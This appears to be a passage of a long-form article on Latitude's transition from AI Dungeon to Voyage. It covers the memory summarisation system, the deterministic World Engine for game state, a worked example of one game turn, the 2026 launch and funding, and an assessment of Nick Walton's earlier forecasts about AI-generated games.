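Walton called his second product Heroes. Latitude's *Become a Trial Pioneer*, an October 2023 page about recruiting testers, describes it as a mode of AI Dungeon with an inventory, quests, levels and skills, the full role-playing game many people had expected AI Dungeon to be. Latitude planned to invite two to five players a month for trials of about three months, so at most about 15 newcomers would be testing it at once.

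Walton reported on Heroes in development logs. It was largely a solo project at first, and a team formed around it later. In his playtests, actions could succeed or fail to varying degrees, whereas AI Dungeon 2 tended to accept whatever the player typed.

AI Dungeon was probably paying for much of this. In early 2026 the podcast's host, James Currier of NFX, said Latitude had been profitable for about two and a half years, and Walton agreed. That would mean Latitude first became profitable around the time of the recruiting page.

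Walton then paused work on Heroes to finish a memory system for AI Dungeon, which Latitude had adapted from the one in Heroes. Once a player has taken eight actions, the software sends the first four, with the replies, to a model trained to summarise stories. It stores the summary as a "memory" and makes another every four actions. Latitude's *All About the Memory System* describes a newer version in which each memory covers six actions.

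The software uses the memories to keep a running summary of the plot. It also converts each memory into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares that list with the one for the player's latest action. If the player returns to the town of Castlebrook, the memories about Castlebrook should match most closely, and the software adds as many of them to the context as will fit.

In the original version, free players could store 25 memories and the most expensive subscription allowed 400. Each memory covers four actions, so these limits correspond to 100 and 1,600 actions. When the store is full, the software deletes the memories it has used least.

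### Why summaries were not enough

Suppose a player with twelve coins spends five on a rope. The summary may leave out the price, or the software may not retrieve that memory when the player next visits a shop. Even if the right sentence reaches the model, the model may not use it. AI Dungeon has long let players write down facts that always stay in the context, but Latitude warns that this doesn't always work either.

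The alternative is a game state, facts that software stores separately from the narration. If the game records that the player has seven coins, the number stays at seven until something changes it, whatever the model writes. Heroes had a game state from early on, but Latitude left it out of AI Dungeon, which the company regards more as collaborative storytelling than as a traditional role-playing game.

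A game state doesn't solve every problem of this kind. Bicking (2025), an independent developer who has experimented with text adventures run by language models, gives the example of a mysterious sound behind a door. The model generates the source of the sound only when the player opens the door, so the hint meant nothing when the player read it. The software can't store a fact that hasn't been set, so avoiding the problem requires the world's creator or the program to set what is behind the door beforehand.

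### Two products called Voyage

In October 2025, Latitude renamed Heroes to Voyage, reusing the name of an experimental platform it had announced in 2021. Digital Trends' *Voyage is an A.I. gaming paradise where bots write the rules* describes the earlier Voyage as a platform for separate games built around AI. Its characters had the same weakness as AI Dungeon's. Walton described them promising players a sword or a dragon that did not exist in the game.

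The shared name makes some of Latitude's pages confusing. The help page on AI Dungeon's memory system says the system came from Voyage, but its copyright notice is from 2024, when the project was still called Heroes. Latitude has probably updated the wording since then, because the features the page attributes to Voyage are those of Heroes.

The new name may also reflect a broader plan. Heroes began as a mode of a fantasy game, but on the podcast Walton described Voyage as a platform for role-playing games of any genre, where people build their own worlds and can play together.

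Estimates of how long the product took differ. Latitude's April 2026 press release, *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming*, cites five years of research and six prototype engines. That goes back to 2021, so it may include the first Voyage. On the podcast, Walton accepted Currier's figure of about a year and a half, which would put the start in mid-2024, months after the first outside testers began playing Heroes. He was probably thinking only of the current version.

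### One turn through the World Engine

The World Engine is Latitude's software for maintaining Voyage's game state and enforcing the game's rules. Latitude calls it deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same result for the same inputs, unlike a language model. According to the press release, it tracks health, inventory, currency, geography and relationships over thousands of turns. The release and Walton both describe a separate program that limits what the model can change, though the release places it "atop" the AI and Walton places it underneath.

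Suppose a player who owns only a rope and seven coins meets a troll and types "throw my silver dagger at the troll". AI Dungeon's model would quite likely describe the dagger in flight, making it part of the story. Voyage should handle the turn roughly as follows. Latitude has described the engine only in outline, so the steps marked "inferred" are likely but undocumented.

1. The player types the action freely, without choosing from a menu.
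2. The software works out that the player wants to attack and needs a dagger to do it. A language model probably does this, since ordinary code can't interpret every possible sentence (inferred).
3. The World Engine checks the inventory and finds no dagger. Latitude says the engine tracks possessions and enforces rules, but whether it rejects the command or makes the character waste a turn is unclear.
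4. If the player did own a dagger, the character's skill and an element of luck, much like a dice roll, would affect the result. Latitude hasn't published the formula.
5. The engine passes its decision to the language model, along with relevant memories of the troll, and the model writes the scene (inferred). The character might reach for an empty sheath while the troll looks on.
6. The engine saves the new state. The inventory still holds a rope and seven coins, and the troll may now be hostile. Latitude confirms that the engine stores relationships, but how it decides that one has changed is also undocumented.

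Latitude says the engine keeps these facts safe so that the AI "can't hallucinate them away", which is plausible for facts already in the game state. But if a model translates the player's words into actions at step 2, or turns the narration into stored facts at step 6, it can make mistakes, and a deterministic engine will reliably preserve any wrong entry. The model could still mention a dagger in the narration, although the next inventory check should expose the error.

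### From expanded beta to public opening

Early in 2026, Walton expected to launch Voyage within a few months. Latitude announced the launch on 21 April, though Outlook Respawn's *Design Your Own World* (2026) describes it as an expanded beta, with a full open beta due later in the year. Latitude opened Voyage to the public on 26 August 2026.

Players describe a world in ordinary language, and the AI handles the code. They can include villains, abilities and main quests in the description, then adjust the details and share the result. Latitude's *Voyage Community Guidelines* require creators to give each published world a content rating. People play by typing their actions, and they can listen to a narrator. In one tester's game, a troll tied up the tester's character and then complained about his own marriage. If players get stuck, a chatbot suggests what to do.

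Outlook Respawn reports that beta testers had met over 160,000 different AI-generated characters and that the average player had made nearly 3,000 choices. Both figures must come from Latitude, since only it has the data. The first is not very informative, because a game that generates characters during play will produce many of them. The second is more impressive, since 3,000 choices would take 25 hours at half a minute each. But Latitude did not give the number of players, and a few very keen testers can raise an average considerably. Latitude also says in its press release that nearly 60% of early users call Voyage "revolutionary", but does not explain whom it asked or how.

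The expanded beta was free, with subscriptions at $15, $30 and $50 to follow. These would add more advanced AI features and lift the limit on how many actions a player could take.

The press release listed Google's AI Futures Fund and several Roblox executives as new investors. Roblox is a platform where users make games for one another, and Walton cites it as a model for letting players create. Craig Donato, Roblox's former chief business officer, is one of the investors and sits on Latitude's board. NFX, Griffin Gaming Partners, Album VC and the image-generation company Midjourney also backed Latitude. The company had raised roughly $4 million by 2021 and did not disclose how much the new investors added.

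Google is also a supplier to Voyage, which combines Latitude's own models with Gemini Flash for images and Gemma for text, audio and video. Depending on Google is probably less risky than depending on OpenAI was, because companies can download Gemma models and run them themselves.

### Can it compete with written games?

GamesBeat's *Latitude launches AI adventure Voyage to kill the scripted RPG* mostly repeats the press release, but ends by noting that AI remains controversial among game developers and that Voyage has yet to show it can challenge big-budget games with carefully written worlds.

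Walton says a story means more to players who have shaped it. On the podcast he described playing an early version from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. His character, a fugitive from a tyrant called the Void Queen, had only one friend, a robot named Sentinel Prime. When an ambush destroyed the robot, Walton tried and failed to rebuild its core. He was close to tears when his roommate came in and asked if he was okay.

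He is not a neutral tester, but the example shows what he thinks scripted games lack. The loss affected him because he had won the robot's friendship himself and no writer had planned its death. He also compared such stories to ChatGPT's answers, which can fascinate the person who asked but bore everyone else. The comparison seems right, and it suggests that Voyage will have trouble producing stories with the wide appeal of a well-written game. It may not need to, since players on the platform share the world, and each gets a different story from it.

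Bicking raises a harder problem. Players can't tell whether a game has succeeded unless it is clear what the game is meant to achieve, and in a story that a model improvises, "it is hard to distinguish intention from accident". The World Engine can make a robot's death permanent, but it can't by itself make the death a good turn in the plot. Walton's afternoon with Sentinel Prime may have been good storytelling by the software or a lucky accident that he made meaningful. Quests and villains written by a world's creator should help, though they bring back some of the planning that Latitude's slogan of "nothing is scripted" appears to rule out.

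Walton said players are right to be sceptical when game studios use AI to make the same product faster but worse, and that they will change their minds only if AI gives them something better. He also said Voyage is not meant to replace human Dungeon Masters or other creators.

### The forecasts of 2020 and 2021

In 2020 and 2021, Walton predicted that games written by AI would progress from text to 2D and then 3D worlds, and that the cost of developing a game would fall from over $100 million to under $100,000.

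The first forecast has come true only in part. Voyage has generated pictures and spoken narration, but players still read and type, and Currier and Walton agreed on the podcast that text was Latitude's main interface. Walton now expects the 3D part to come from world models such as Google's Genie, which generate a scene that users can move through. He said that Genie's worlds lasted about 60 seconds before their memory faded, and had no rules, no way to progress and no multiplayer. He plans to connect such models to the World Engine once they become better and cheaper.

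The cost forecast is harder to judge because Latitude has not published what Voyage cost. The platform must have cost far more than $100,000, since five years' pay for one engineer would exceed that. The forecast looks better if it is about individual games. Walton says a user can build a world on Voyage in minutes to hours, and he agreed with Currier that Latitude could turn an existing book or film series into one in a couple of days. In 2021, the company had spoken of months. But these are mostly text games, and the $100 million productions he compared them with have detailed 3D worlds, so the forecast has come true only for a much simpler kind of game.

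AI is also reducing the work of building the platform. Walton described writing a detailed specification and leaving an AI to program from it for a couple of hours. Another system can read a thousand player reports in two minutes and pick out the ten most important problems. The AI then inspects the game state and the code to find the cause. Walton said he was making more code contributions than anyone else at Latitude, and that about half of its latest hires were former founders or close to it. A small team can presumably build more this way than it could in 2021, though he gave no figures for the work saved.

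Some of the cost has also moved from development to play. A studio that writes its dialogue in advance pays for it once, but Voyage generates new text for every turn, so its costs rise with the number of turns people take. A popular world can therefore be expensive to run even if it was cheap to make.
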